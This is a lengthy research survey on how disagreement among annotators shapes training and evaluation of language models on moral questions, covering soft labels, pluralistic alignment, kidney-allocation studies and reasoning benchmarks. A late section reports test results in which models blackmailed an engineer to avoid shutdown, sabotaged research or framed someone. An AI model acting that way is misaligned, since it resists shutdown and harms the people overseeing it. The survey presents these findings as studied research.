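The most recent Learning with Disagreements competition tested both kinds of prediction on a larger scale. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition's four datasets, which cover sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another. None is about ethics. Fifteen teams submitted systems to predict the spread of labels, each annotator's label, or both. The organisers dropped cross-entropy and scored the predicted spread with the Manhattan distance or, for rating scales, a measure that penalises a prediction more the further it is from the actual ratings.

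The winning system, described in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), prompted a language model with as many of an annotator's earlier answers as possible. These examples made a large difference, but adding the annotator's age, gender and similar details made almost none. Predicting individuals was still difficult. On the irony data, which had 506 annotators, the winner was wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most common answer. No other team did significantly better than always giving the most common answer.

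### How much of the disagreement is signal?

Many researchers now say that disagreement among annotators is useful information rather than error. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites as evidence an experiment on whether one sentence follows from another, in which disagreement persisted as the researchers collected more ratings. If the disagreement had all been random error around one answer, a clear favourite should have emerged on most items. However, disagreement can also persist because annotators interpret the text differently.

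Annotator-specific models also need enough labels from each person. The annotators in *Learning Moral Diversity* labelled about 5,000 tweets each on average, which few crowd workers would do. To reduce the number of labels needed, the model in *ACTOR* (2023) selects which annotator to ask about which item. It performed about as well as with full training while using around 30% of the annotation budget. People's ratings can also be predictable from few examples. In the competition's sarcasm data, 872 annotators gave about 37 ratings each on a six-point scale, and the winner's average error was 15.6% of the scale's range, compared with 23.9% for always predicting the most common rating. Sarcasm may be an easy case, since a few ratings are enough to show that someone prefers the low end of a scale. Learning when a person thinks loyalty outweighs honesty would probably take many more.

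Even when a dataset keeps every label, its annotators may not represent the model's users. If the researcher knows which group each annotator belongs to, they can reweight the labels to match the users. Suppose 60% of the annotators are managers and the rest are junior employees, and that 80% of the managers and 30% of the junior employees call the ignored phone calls wrong. The soft label for "wrong" is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60. If only 10% of the model's users are managers and the rest are junior employees, the reweighted label is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.35, and the majority verdict changes. The researcher couldn't make this correction if the dataset stored only the verdict "wrong".

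Reweighting works only if the data includes enough people from each group. If a group makes up 10% of the annotators, five randomly chosen annotators will include none of its members 59% of the time. In the simulations by Ivey and colleagues, five labels per item were enough to recover a group's views with 92% accuracy when the group made up 30% of annotators, but a 10% group needed more than fifteen. It would be cheaper to recruit more people from the small group than to collect more labels from everyone. Xu and Jurgens add that group membership doesn't reliably predict what an individual thinks, so a model that relies on group membership may reproduce stereotypes of the people it was supposed to include.

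A further difficulty is that the person asking a deployed model about the phone call usually isn't one of the annotators whose judgements it learned to predict. Averaging over the annotators worked well in the competition, where the three best systems all built their soft labels from predictions of individuals. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), which describes the second-placed system, reports that this gave competitive results. Averaging failed for the flexible layer in *Learning Moral Diversity*, probably because most of the 23 annotators had never labelled similar tweets, whereas the competition systems could average over the people who had labelled each item. All the competition's test annotators had also appeared in the training data, so its results don't show how well such systems would predict the judgements of people they weren't trained on. A model could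 instead ask the user for a few sample judgements and treat them as a new annotator, although whether people should get verdicts fitted to their own opinions is a separate question.

A researcher who keeps every label also keeps the mistakes, and may treat an error caused by tiredness as a difference in perspective. Ivey and colleagues found some evidence that this matters. They trained models to predict how different groups would rate the politeness of a text, and tested them on annotators who hadn't contributed to the training data. Models trained on every individual label did worse than models trained on NUTMEG's labels, and even majority voting often helped by removing noise. When they repeated the test with offensiveness, the method of combining labels made no significant difference. So it is worth removing errors before treating the remaining disagreement as meaningful, but the benefit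 depends on the task.

The most direct way to find the errors is to ask the annotators. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences and explained each label. They later reviewed all the labels and explanations, including their own. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still stood by it, and as genuine variation otherwise. This would suit moral cases well, since an annotator who had overlooked the client meeting could withdraw "wrong", while one who thinks the boss comes first could keep it. The method is expensive, and researchers can't always tell why somebody withdrew a label. A person who changes their answer after reading three colleagues' explanations may have noticed a mistake, or may just not want to disagree with the others.

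## What should a model say when several answers are reasonable?

Someone tells a chatbot that they didn't answer three calls from their boss during a client meeting, and asks whether this was wrong. Suppose 57% of people would say yes, because an employee should pick up by the third call, 40% would say no, because the client's time came first, and 3% would say that the boss deserved it and the employee should block the number. A model can learn these shares from soft labels, but the shares don't determine what it should tell the person.

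### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three aims. Overton pluralism means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers. It is named after the Overton window, a political science term for the ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Steerable pluralism means answering from a specified perspective or set of values. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population gives it.

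| Aim | Input | Training target | Result for the phone calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | The case | A text that covers every reasonable answer | "Many people would expect you to pick up by the third call, but others would say the client came first." |
| Steerable | The case and a perspective, such as "loyalty to an employer comes first" | The answer that follows from that perspective | "Yes, you should have picked up." |
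| Distributional | The case | The population's shares | 57% of users get "wrong", 40% get "fine" and 3% get "block the number" |

For the Overton target, Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying people, grouping similar answers, and polling people again on which groups are reasonable. Someone still has to combine the reasonable answers into a reply. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to write such replies. An earlier system needed several models, plus another to merge their outputs.

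To train a steerable model, researchers label each case once for each perspective a, and the model learns p(y | x, a). This moves part of the hidden context into the input, so two annotators who disagree about loyalty no longer give conflicting labels to identical inputs. Annotator-specific models do much the same, but use the person instead of a perspective as the input. The distributional target is a soft label, provided that the annotators come from the right population.

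In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) describe a different test for each aim. They score a range of answers on coverage, the share of reasonable answers it includes, and validity, the share of its answers that are reasonable. If only the two common answers about the phone calls are reasonable, a reply that lists all three has full coverage but 67% validity, while a reply that gives only "wrong" has full validity but 50% coverage.

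Steering can change a model's answer without bringing it closer to the views of the group it is meant to represent. Suppose 65% of people over 60 would call ignoring the boss wrong. A model that normally gives "wrong" a probability of 57% might raise it to 90% when told that the user is 70. The change is in the right direction, but the error has grown from 8 points to 25, probably because of a stereotype.

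A predicted distribution can also match a group's answers well overall and still omit a minority view. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, a group splits 70–20–10 over three answers and the model predicts 70–30–0. The model misplaces only a tenth of the probability, but it gives no weight to the answer held by one person in ten.

Standard training for chat assistants seems to make distributional pluralism harder. Pretraining rewards a model for reproducing how often people write each answer, while preference training favours whichever reply scores highest. Sorensen and colleagues gave survey and personality questions to models from before and after this later training. In 23 of 24 comparisons, the later version's answers were further from people's. For Gemma 7B, a small Google model, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52, where 0 is a perfect match. *PERSPECTRA* (2026)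 cites several other studies that found a similar narrowing. But the earlier versions weren't close to people either. Every model's answers were further from Americans' answers than Japanese people's were, at a distance of 0.26.

### Labelling the values behind a verdict

A range of answers is more useful if the reply explains why people differ. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduces ValuePrism, a dataset that labels situations with considerations instead of verdicts. The researchers selected 31,000 situations from the questions visitors had typed into Delphi's website, and GPT-4 generated about 218,000 values, rights and duties relevant to them. GPT-4 also marked whether each consideration supports the act, opposes it, or could do either. For example, honesty counts against lying to protect a friend's feelings, while the friend's well-being counts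 in favour of it.

In a sample of the data, all three annotators approved 91% of the considerations and 87% of the supporting or opposing labels. Crowd workers could add missing considerations but did so only 0.35% of the time. This low rate is weaker evidence of completeness than it seems, because thinking of a new consideration takes more effort than approving one. The researchers also recruited 613 people from varied backgrounds and found no significant differences between groups in how much they agreed with the considerations, but all 613 lived in the United States.

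The researchers then trained a model called Kaleido on this data. It generates 100 candidate considerations for a situation and filters out the irrelevant and repetitive ones. It can also turn the rest into a verdict:

verdict(a) = Σ_v relevance(v, a) × direction(v, a)

The model scores an act by multiplying each consideration's weight, relevance and direction, then adding the results. For simplicity, let the direction be +1 for support and −1 for opposition. Suppose a lie would protect a friend's well-being. If honesty has a relevance of 0.9 and the friend's well-being 0.8, and both have a weight of 1, the lie scores −0.9 + 0.8 = −0.1, which is narrowly against it. A user who wants to leave honesty out can set its weight to zero, and the score becomes +0.8.

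Kaleido recalculates relevance and direction for every situation, so its sum differs from the similar-looking fixed-weight model that failed on the poker example. When "Leticia kisses Marco" becomes "Leticia kisses Marco when he is sick", health becomes relevant and counts against the kiss. Honesty could likewise lose its relevance in a game of bluff.

People preferred the largest Kaleido model's lists of considerations to GPT-4's in 58% of comparisons. Part of this preference may be for longer lists, because a smaller version also reached 58% when the researchers set it to list more considerations, but only 39% when they set it to list fewer. A bigger weakness is that Kaleido learned relevance from what GPT-4 happened to list. Its relevance scores, which the verdict depends on, correlated at only 0.25 to 0.31 with the share of people who found a consideration relevant.

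On short ETHICS scenarios, Kaleido's verdicts matched the labels 78% of the time, compared with 86% for Delphi. On Social Chemistry they matched 48%, barely above the 47% from always choosing the most common answer, while Delphi scored 78%. Delphi, unlike Kaleido, had been trained on these labels, so the comparison mainly shows that a list of considerations isn't enough to predict how people weigh them. Kaleido did better at recognising disputes, giving less certain verdicts on scenarios that people had marked as ambiguous or controversial, although nobody had trained it to detect them.

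### Steering by values

*Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) steers a model without further training. The user sets a target between 0 and 1 for each of up to six moral values: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each value, a language model reads five similar examples with human labels, then explains and scores how strongly each candidate reply expresses that value. A simple formula picks the reply whose scores are closest to the targets.

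Suppose reply A scores 0.9 for care and 0.7 for authority, and reply B scores 0.6 and 0.2. For a user who wants high care and low authority, the target is (1, 0), and the distances are

- A: √(0.1² + 0.7²) = 0.71
- B: √(0.4² + 0.2²) = 0.45

so the formula picks B. If the user wants both values high, the distances become 0.32 and 0.89, and it picks A. The language model never chooses a reply itself, which reduces the influence of its own preferences. It also needs to score the replies only once, however many users with different values ask.

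The researchers tested the method on 336 morally loaded questions from Reddit, each with at least two replies. It chose the reply closest to the target 55% to 59% of the time, depending on the model and settings. That beat both random choice and describing the target in the prompt, but it isn't accurate enough to rely on. Using a much larger model raised accuracy only from 58.1% to 58.9%. On a second dataset, about qualities like helpfulness and verbosity, the same change raised it from 59.0% to 68.4%. The moral labels may be part of the problem, because only three annotators labelled each reply, and each could have had a different moral rule in mind.

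Choosing the right reply also doesn't prove that a model applied the right values. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of decisions in organisations, found that models could be about equally accurate in one domain while differing widely in how well their decision process matched the organisation's. This difference would matter in a new case where the model's values and the organisation's led to different decisions.

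### Spreading a case over ethical theories

*Beyond Binary Moral Judgment* (Aijaz, Goel and colleagues, 2026) replaces the verdict with three numbers that add up to 1 and represent how far a case reflects consequentialism (which judges acts by their outcomes), virtue ethics and deontology. A second stage assigns the case to one of 15 narrower theories, such as act utilitarianism or the ethics of care. The dataset has 450 cases, 30 for each narrower theory, mostly from online forums. Where the researchers couldn't find enough cases, they used the language model DeepSeek to write the rest.

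The system named the intended theory 88.9% of the time, compared with 6.7% for guessing. It scored 77.8% when given only the text of the case, without the three theory scores or labelled facts such as the severity of the consequences. Removing just the theory scores lowered accuracy to 85.6%. If the test set was a fifth of the data, or 90 cases, the drop is three cases. DeepSeek produced the theory scores, and the researchers treated them as correct after an expert compared several models' scores with human annotations.

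A case with scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 is mostly about duties, but the scores don't show whether the act was right. Two theories may have equal scores and agree completely about what to do. The researchers acknowledge that their system doesn't resolve conflicts between theories. They also rescaled its probabilities to look more decisive, which cut the average entropy, a measure of their spread, from 1.66 to 0.61. How evenly a case appears to be split between theories therefore depends partly on the rescaling, which has nothing to do with the case.

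### Who gets the kidney?

All these methods assume that the model has an answer to give, but people sometimes refuse to make hard choices. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, given each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. In a pilot study with 15 questions, 60 people had to choose a patient, while another 62 could also choose to flip a coin. The second group chose the coin in 275 of 930 answers, or 30%.

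The people who chose to flip a coin often seem to have had a preference that they didn't want to act on. If they had no preference and would have picked at random when forced, splitting their answers evenly should reproduce the results of the group that had to choose. An even split gives the more popular patient 77% of the choices, but the forced group gave that patient 83%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 70% of the coin-flippers leaned towards the more popular patient. McElfresh and colleagues list several possible reasons for not choosing, including conflicting considerations and a reluctance to "play god". A label from a forced choice records neither the reluctance to choose nor the reasons for it.

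Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, asked language models 14 such questions, 60 times each. In the version without a coin, people picked the less popular patient in 17.3% of answers, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% for the models. This comparison is a little unfair, since one person answering the same question 60 times would probably be consistent too. The researchers reply that a single deployed model may advise on many cases, which is a good reason to worry about consistency. If the model always favours the lighter drinker, heavier drinkers lose every time, even though some human judges would have chosen them.

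The option to flip a coin is a better test of hesitation, and the models hardly ever chose it. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, but still much less often than people did. Replacing the coin flip with options such as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference overall.

The models also weighed the patients' traits differently from people. They usually agreed with people when one patient was better on every trait, but when the traits conflicted, they often chose the patient fewer people had chosen. For example, both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while people sometimes chose an older one if the younger drank heavily and had a history of cancer. People can also decide on a single trait. In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), one participant who felt stuck between two patients decided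 by how many years each would gain, but only after considering the other traits.

Dickerson and colleagues then fine-tuned four models on human decisions from McElfresh and colleagues' larger survey, in which 132 people made 40 decisions each. They trained the models on each person's first 30 decisions, 3,960 in total, and tested them on the last ten. The table gives the share of test decisions that each model predicted correctly. The last two rows show simpler programs trained only on this dataset.

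| Model | Two options, before | Two options, after | With a coin, before | With a coin, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 54.3% | 69.3% | 40.9% | 57.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.9% | 73.6% | 45.9% | 59.4% |
| Qwen-3-14B | 58.0% | 76.7% | 45.2% | 65.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.1% | 72.1% | 41.4% | 56.4% |
| Small neural network | – | 76.6% | – | 66.6% |
| Decision tree | – | 77.6% | – | 64.4% |

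Fine-tuning improved Qwen-3-14B by 19 points when there were two options and by 21 when it could also choose to flip a coin. These are large gains from a small dataset, but a decision tree, which asks a short series of questions about the patients' traits, did about as well. The fine-tuned models probably learned how the average participant weighs age, drinking and dependents. They may not have been able to do much better, since people disagreed and the prompts contained no information about who was deciding.

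Fine-tuning taught the models to flip coins but not when to flip them. Over 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed over 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. Before fine-tuning, these models never chose the coin, so they got every case where the person had flipped one wrong. Their average accuracy was 43% with those cases included and 56% without them, which suggests that people flipped a coin in about a quarter of cases. If a model flipped at random, roughly 75% of its flips would therefore be in cases where people had made a choice, so it may not do much worse than the fine-tuned models.

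Some of these errors are unavoidable, because one person may flip a coin where another chooses easily. Dickerson and colleagues suggest training models to match the distribution of people's choices. Training with cross-entropy on individual decisions already pushes a model's probabilities towards that distribution, so it would be worth checking whether the probabilities are better than the model's single answers.

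It is also unclear whether a model should copy people who flip a coin. If two patients have equally strong claims, a coin gives them equal chances, which seems fair. But Hadi Hosseini, who led the study, says in *Who gets the kidney?*, a Penn State news article (Fetzer, 2026), that people may flip coins because they don't want to accept agency. The labels record that someone chose the coin, but not why. If people choose it to avoid responsibility, a model that copies them still determines who gets the kidney, and it would do better to abstain and pass the case to the transplant team.

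### Fringe answers and bad values

Distributional pluralism would be a strange way to give advice. In the phone example, 30,000 out of every million users would be told to block their boss's number. Anyone who asked twice would get two different answers about half the time (1 − 0.57² − 0.40² − 0.03² = 0.51). Sorensen and colleagues note that common but harmful opinions would come up even more often, and suggest removing unreasonable answers first. Users would then get "wrong" 59% of the time and "fine" 41% of the time, but each would still see one answer with no sign of the other. The method makes more sense for simulating a survey, where a researcher wants to know the share of people who give each answer.

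Presenting a range avoids this, but someone has to decide what belongs in it. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is some inconclusive evidence for it or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Because a common prejudice could pass the popularity test, they also allow restrictions imposed from above, such as safety rules. The choice of cut-off also affects which answers are included. "Block the number" qualifies if an answer needs 2% support, but not if it needs 5%. Under the less strict rating instructions in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026), a reply is acceptable if it presents two or more mainstream views, but raters have to judge which views are mainstream.

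The best reply is that every model limits which answers it presents. A model that always answers "wrong" presents only one, and its users can't see what it left out. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) calls for setting these limits through public procedures that respect rights and that people can challenge. A model can also reduce false balance by reporting how much support each answer has, although Sorensen and colleagues say that language models struggled to do this as of 2024.

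Developers might prefer the model to stay neutral. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) recommends a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, on highly contested issues, but warns that a neutral answer can hide a biased framing. A neutral answer may also leave views out. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a study in which models that covered more viewpoints tended to score lower on political neutrality.

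A more serious problem is that steering also works for bad values. The method from Adams and colleagues was about as accurate when the target was the lowest score on all six moral values as when it was the highest. A steering method should do this, but they warn that malicious users could exploit it. Milder abuse would be more common. For example, a user who ignored the boss's calls could get the verdict they wanted by asking for an answer that puts the client first.

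A model can partly solve this by stating the condition its answer depends on. "If loyalty to your employer comes first, you should have picked up" can be true whether or not the reader values loyalty. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) adds that a model should tell users when their view conflicts with other reasonable ones, and should revise its answer in response to reasons rather than pressure. These practices would help a user who wants honest advice, but they do nothing to stop someone who wants a model to act on cruel values.

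### Fixed answers for clear cases

A model needs some answers that steering can't change. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish reasonable answers from correct ones, which people can verify conclusively or which an overwhelming majority from varied backgrounds would accept. By this definition, whether one may poison the boss's coffee has a correct answer. In training, researchers could give such a case the same label under every perspective, so that p(y | x, a) no longer depends on the perspective a. They would reserve a range of answers, and the choice of perspective, for cases like the phone calls.

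People can agree on these answers without sharing a moral theory. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of incompletely theorized agreements, in which people accept the same outcome for different reasons. One person may condemn the poisoning because of the boss's rights and another because of the suffering, but both would give it the same label.

Some evidence suggests that models can treat clear cases differently from contested ones. Sorensen and colleagues wrote 20 one-sided situations, ten good and ten bad, and Kaleido produced no considerations in favour of the bad acts or against the good ones. The test was small and used only extreme cases, so it doesn't show that Kaleido never would. The kidney study is also mildly encouraging, since the models nearly always agreed with people when one patient was better on every count.

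However, if the consensus is mistaken, fixing the answer prevents users from steering the model away from the mistake. This is a good reason to keep the list of fixed answers short and to let people challenge it. It will also be hard to decide what belongs on the list. Most people would fix the answer on poisoning a colleague and leave the phone calls open, but they would disagree about reading a teenager's diary.

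## Can reasons replace verdicts as the training target?

Two annotators can give a case the same label for different reasons and then disagree about the next case. Suppose an employee ignored three calls from their boss, and Anna and Ben both think this was wrong. Anna thinks so because the employee had promised to be reachable, and Ben because the boss might have had an emergency. They then learn that the boss had texted "not urgent" beforehand. Ben changes his mind, but Anna doesn't. A model trained only on their first two labels couldn't have predicted this, because the labels were identical, but it might have if it had also learned their reasons.

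A reason can also cover cases that are missing from the training data. In the poker example, no number of labels for the other three cells could teach a model that bluffing is acceptable, but an explanation such as "lying spoils a conversation because people there expect the truth" might. This works only if the model can apply the explanation to a card game, which a language model is more likely to do than the small networks in that example.

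### Same verdicts, different reasons

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that match people's verdicts also give the same reasons. They selected 500 items from ETHICS, 100 from each of its five parts, and collected new judgements of each from three annotators. On the commonsense items, annotators who called an act wrong also marked which of ten principles it broke, such as avoiding harm, keeping promises and showing respect. On the deontology items, they also chose a reason for accepting or rejecting the excuse. Seven language models did the same tasks.

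The three strongest models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) matched the annotators' majority label on 88% to 89% of items. To compare principles, the researchers used the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of principles both judges chose divided by the number at least one chose. If Anna marks harm and promises while a model marks harm and respect, the overlap is 1/3.

| Reasons compared | Two annotators | Two of the strongest models | An annotator and a model |
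|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, commonsense items (overlap) | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Principles, deontology items (overlap) | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
| Why the excuse works or fails, deontology items (agreement) | 63.2% | 76.7% | 53.7% |
| Why the claim is fair or unfair, justice items (agreement) | 72.7% | 76.0% | 64.8% |

The first column shows that two annotators also chose quite different principles, so most of the mismatch between people and models in the last column would also occur between any two people. The overlap between people and models is only 0.07 lower than the overlap between annotators on the commonsense items, and 0.03 lower on the deontology items. The last column also includes four weaker models.

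The better evidence is that the models' reasons differed from people's in a consistent direction. One deontology item asks "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and gives the excuse "No because I stole this car." The annotators and models all rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators marked it as irrelevant to the toll, while every model marked it as morally wrong. Across the deontology items, annotators chose "irrelevant" most often (37.9%), while the strongest models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time. Promise-keeping was the principle annotators mentioned most often on these items, and the models mentioned it much less.

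This difference could matter in a later case. Someone who rejects the excuse as irrelevant would also reject "No because I bought this car yesterday", but someone who objected only to the theft would have no reason to. Machidon and colleagues didn't test such cases, so we don't know whether the models' different reasons would lead them to different verdicts. The models may also have read the option "morally wrong" more broadly than the annotators did. The annotators all came from a pool of five people with a broadly Central European background, so their preference for promise-keeping may not be typical.

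### Grading the reasoning

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) goes further and grades a model's reasoning without deciding which verdict is right. In some of its 1,000 dilemmas, a person asks for advice, for example on whether to eat a friend's unappealing cooking. In others, an AI system has to make the decision itself, such as whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

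For each dilemma, an expert in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning, and a second expert reviewed them. The 53 experts produced 23,018 criteria in total. Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). For the phone calls, a short set might be

- +3: recognises that the boss may have had an emergency
- +2: weighs that possibility against the client's interests
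- +1: suggests a way to do both, such as a quick text
- −3: advises lying to the boss about the calls

An answer satisfies a positive criterion by meeting it and a negative one by avoiding it. The idea of the score is then

score = 100 × (weight of the satisfied criteria) / (weight of all the criteria)

where the weights count without their signs. An answer that satisfies everything except the text message scores 100 × 8/9 = 89. If it also advises lying, it scores 100 × 5/9 = 56. It can call the employee right or wrong and get either score.

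The researchers checked this on 30 dilemmas by having experts write good answers for opposite conclusions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, which isn't a significant difference. Even careful 500-word answers by experts therefore scored well below perfect on average.

A language model decides whether an answer meets each criterion. Chiu and colleagues used it to grade the reasoning that 14 models from 2025 wrote before answering 500 of the dilemmas. The table gives the share of criteria the models met.

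| What the criteria test | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 52.7% | 32.1% | 69.1% |
| Clear reasoning | 53.6% | 32.1% | 71.0% |
| Logical reasoning that weighs considerations against each other | 47.9% | 26.9% | 65.1% |
| Helpful advice | 50.1% | 27.0% | 71.1% |
| Avoiding harmful or illegal advice | 81.1% | 72.0% | 85.5% |

The models did best at avoiding harm and worst at weighing considerations. Their harm-avoidance scores may overstate their ability, since an empty response would satisfy every negative criterion. Their poor performance at weighing considerations is harder to dismiss, because dilemmas require it.

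Smaller models often beat larger ones from the same company. Chiu and colleagues suspect that small models write out more of their reasoning, which gives them more chances to meet a criterion. When the researchers divided each model's score by the average length of its reasoning, in thousands of characters, the largest model came first in four of the five families where a smaller one had led. So the uncorrected score partly measures how much a model writes.

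### Did the criteria ask too much?

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think MoReBench makes models look worse than they are. An ordinary answer follows one line of argument and leaves out much that its writer knows, whereas the experts who wrote the benchmark's criteria listed everything a good answer might include. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write criteria too. On 100 dilemmas, criteria written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 captured 83.6% to 89.0% of the content of the experts' criteria, while the same models' ordinary answers scored 68% to 72%.

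The models also listed considerations that the experts had missed. Zhu and Lazar compared 11 models' criteria with the human ones on 100 dilemmas chosen to favour the experts. Across all 11 comparisons, they counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's criteria and 2,542 only in the human ones. Many of the models' extra points were about how to reason, such as presenting both sides fairly or admitting uncertainty. If we count only consequences, duties, rights and the obligations of particular roles, the totals are close, at 1,448 for the models and 1,330 for the experts.

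Zhu and Lazar then examined the human criteria. MoReBench's experts were told to write criteria that most good answers would meet, whatever their line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 criteria for the public dilemmas against this rule, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed its proposed changes. Together, the two models rewrote 44% of the criteria. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

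This is good evidence that the original scores understate the models' knowledge. A criterion like "explains that the client's deadline outweighs the boss's likely reason for calling" penalises any answer that sides with the boss, which MoReBench wasn't supposed to do. But "considers the client's interests" is much easier to satisfy, and an answer can meet it without weighing those interests against anything, so the more general criteria were bound to raise scores. After the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. This could mean that the two reason about ethics almost equally well, or that the test no longer measures the difference between them.

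The other result raises a similar doubt. Llama-3.2 3B's criteria captured 81.2% of the human ones, not far below the best models. Yet in the tests described earlier, an unrelated story easily swayed this model even when the right choice was clear. The model can evidently list what matters in a dilemma without reliably using it to choose. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that writing criteria is a different task from organising a sound answer, and that their results don't settle whether models reach their judgements for the right reasons.

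### A standard without an answer key

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar's *Beyond Verdicts* surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. All but one tested verdicts, and 75% compared them with a supposedly correct answer. About half asked models to justify their verdicts, and 39% graded the quality of the reasoning. None checked whether the verdicts were actually based on the justifications.

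Snoswell and colleagues argue that outside extreme cases, researchers should stop looking for a correct answer. Reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral problems, and different ways of combining their judgements give different results. In a society with many moral views, we don't ask our neighbours to hold a particular one. We ask them to be reasonable, and the paper proposes the same standard for models. A reasonable model

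- gives verdicts within an acceptable range
- can justify them with adequate reasons
- treats morally similar cases alike
- makes understandable mistakes

People can cooperate with someone like this without sharing their views, because they can predict how that person will respond to a reason. A justification helps only if the person giving it would accept the same consideration in similar cases. We can predict what Ben will think about the "not urgent" text from his worry about an emergency only if that worry is sincere.

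This standard gives reasons a larger role, but deciding which verdicts are acceptable and which cases are similar still requires moral judgements about cases. Snoswell and colleagues say that no paper in their survey had tested whether models stay within an acceptable range, although 15% of the papers assessed in some way whether verdicts were reasonable.

They also see a practical use for reasons in training. Recognising good work is usually easier than producing it. If researchers gathered many examples of good moral reasoning, they could train one model to recognise it and then reward another model for producing it.

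### Training on explanations

A developer can also train a model directly on written explanations. The loss is the cross-entropy from before, added up over the words of the target text:

loss = −Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

Here y_t is the t-th word, though in practice models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the target is a 200-word explanation followed by a one-word verdict, the verdict supplies one of the 201 terms, so most of the training goes into predicting the explanation. The model learns the reasons the same way it learned labels, by making the annotator's text more probable.

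Companies have begun to use this approach with written principles. OpenAI's deliberative alignment teaches a model the company's written safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it responds. Snoswell and colleagues cite it as an example of training with a model that checks answers. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a constitution that describes Claude's values and character. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic favours good judgement over rigid rules.

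Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how Anthropic turns the constitution into training examples:

1. The researchers divide the constitution into sections.
2. Claude writes a request from a user who needs help with a difficult problem, such as settling a copyright dispute over AI-generated content, and then improves it.
3. Claude answers, with instructions to follow the constitution.
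4. Claude rereads the conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrites the answer to fit it better.

In many of these conversations, the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and Claude has to give thoughtful advice.

The same paper comes closest to directly comparing training on right actions with training on reasons. Anthropic had found that its models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional tests, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three such tests, involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

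| Training examples | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar situations in which the assistant does the right thing | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of situations, with more ethical reasoning in the replies | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical problems | 3 million | about 1% |
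| The same advice without the final rewriting | – | 19% |

In the examples behind both the second and third rows, the assistant behaved well, but adding reasons cut misbehaviour to about a fifth of its level with right actions alone. The advice examples look nothing like the tests, because in them a user has the dilemma and Claude only talks about it, while in the tests Claude itself has to act. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader check for bad behaviour. This is what we would expect if reasons help a model with cases it hasn't seen.

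The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of reasoning. To get replies with more reasoning, the researchers added instructions while generating the examples and removed them before training, and those instructions may have improved the replies in other ways. In the last row, advice written to follow the constitution hardly helped without the final rewriting, although it presumably still contained reasons. The rewriting may have improved the reasons, the advice itself, or both.

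The tests also had obvious right answers. Hardly anyone thinks it is acceptable for an assistant to blackmail an engineer, so the results don't show whether training on reasons would help in cases where people disagree, such as the boss's phone calls. Kutasov and colleagues' impression is that teaching principles and showing right actions together works best.

They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves well. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The documents taught the constitution's contents better than conversations did, but the researchers warn that a model might memorise the constitution without adopting its values.

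### Criteria and principles are labels too

Training on reasons has several of the same problems as training on verdicts. Each MoReBench criterion has a single weight, which one expert chose and another could edit. If the first thinks a possible emergency is critically important and the second thinks it only slightly important, the benchmark doesn't record their disagreement. More than half of the experts were American. A language model then decides whether an answer meets the criterion. That decision is also a label, and even two human experts sometimes disagreed about it.

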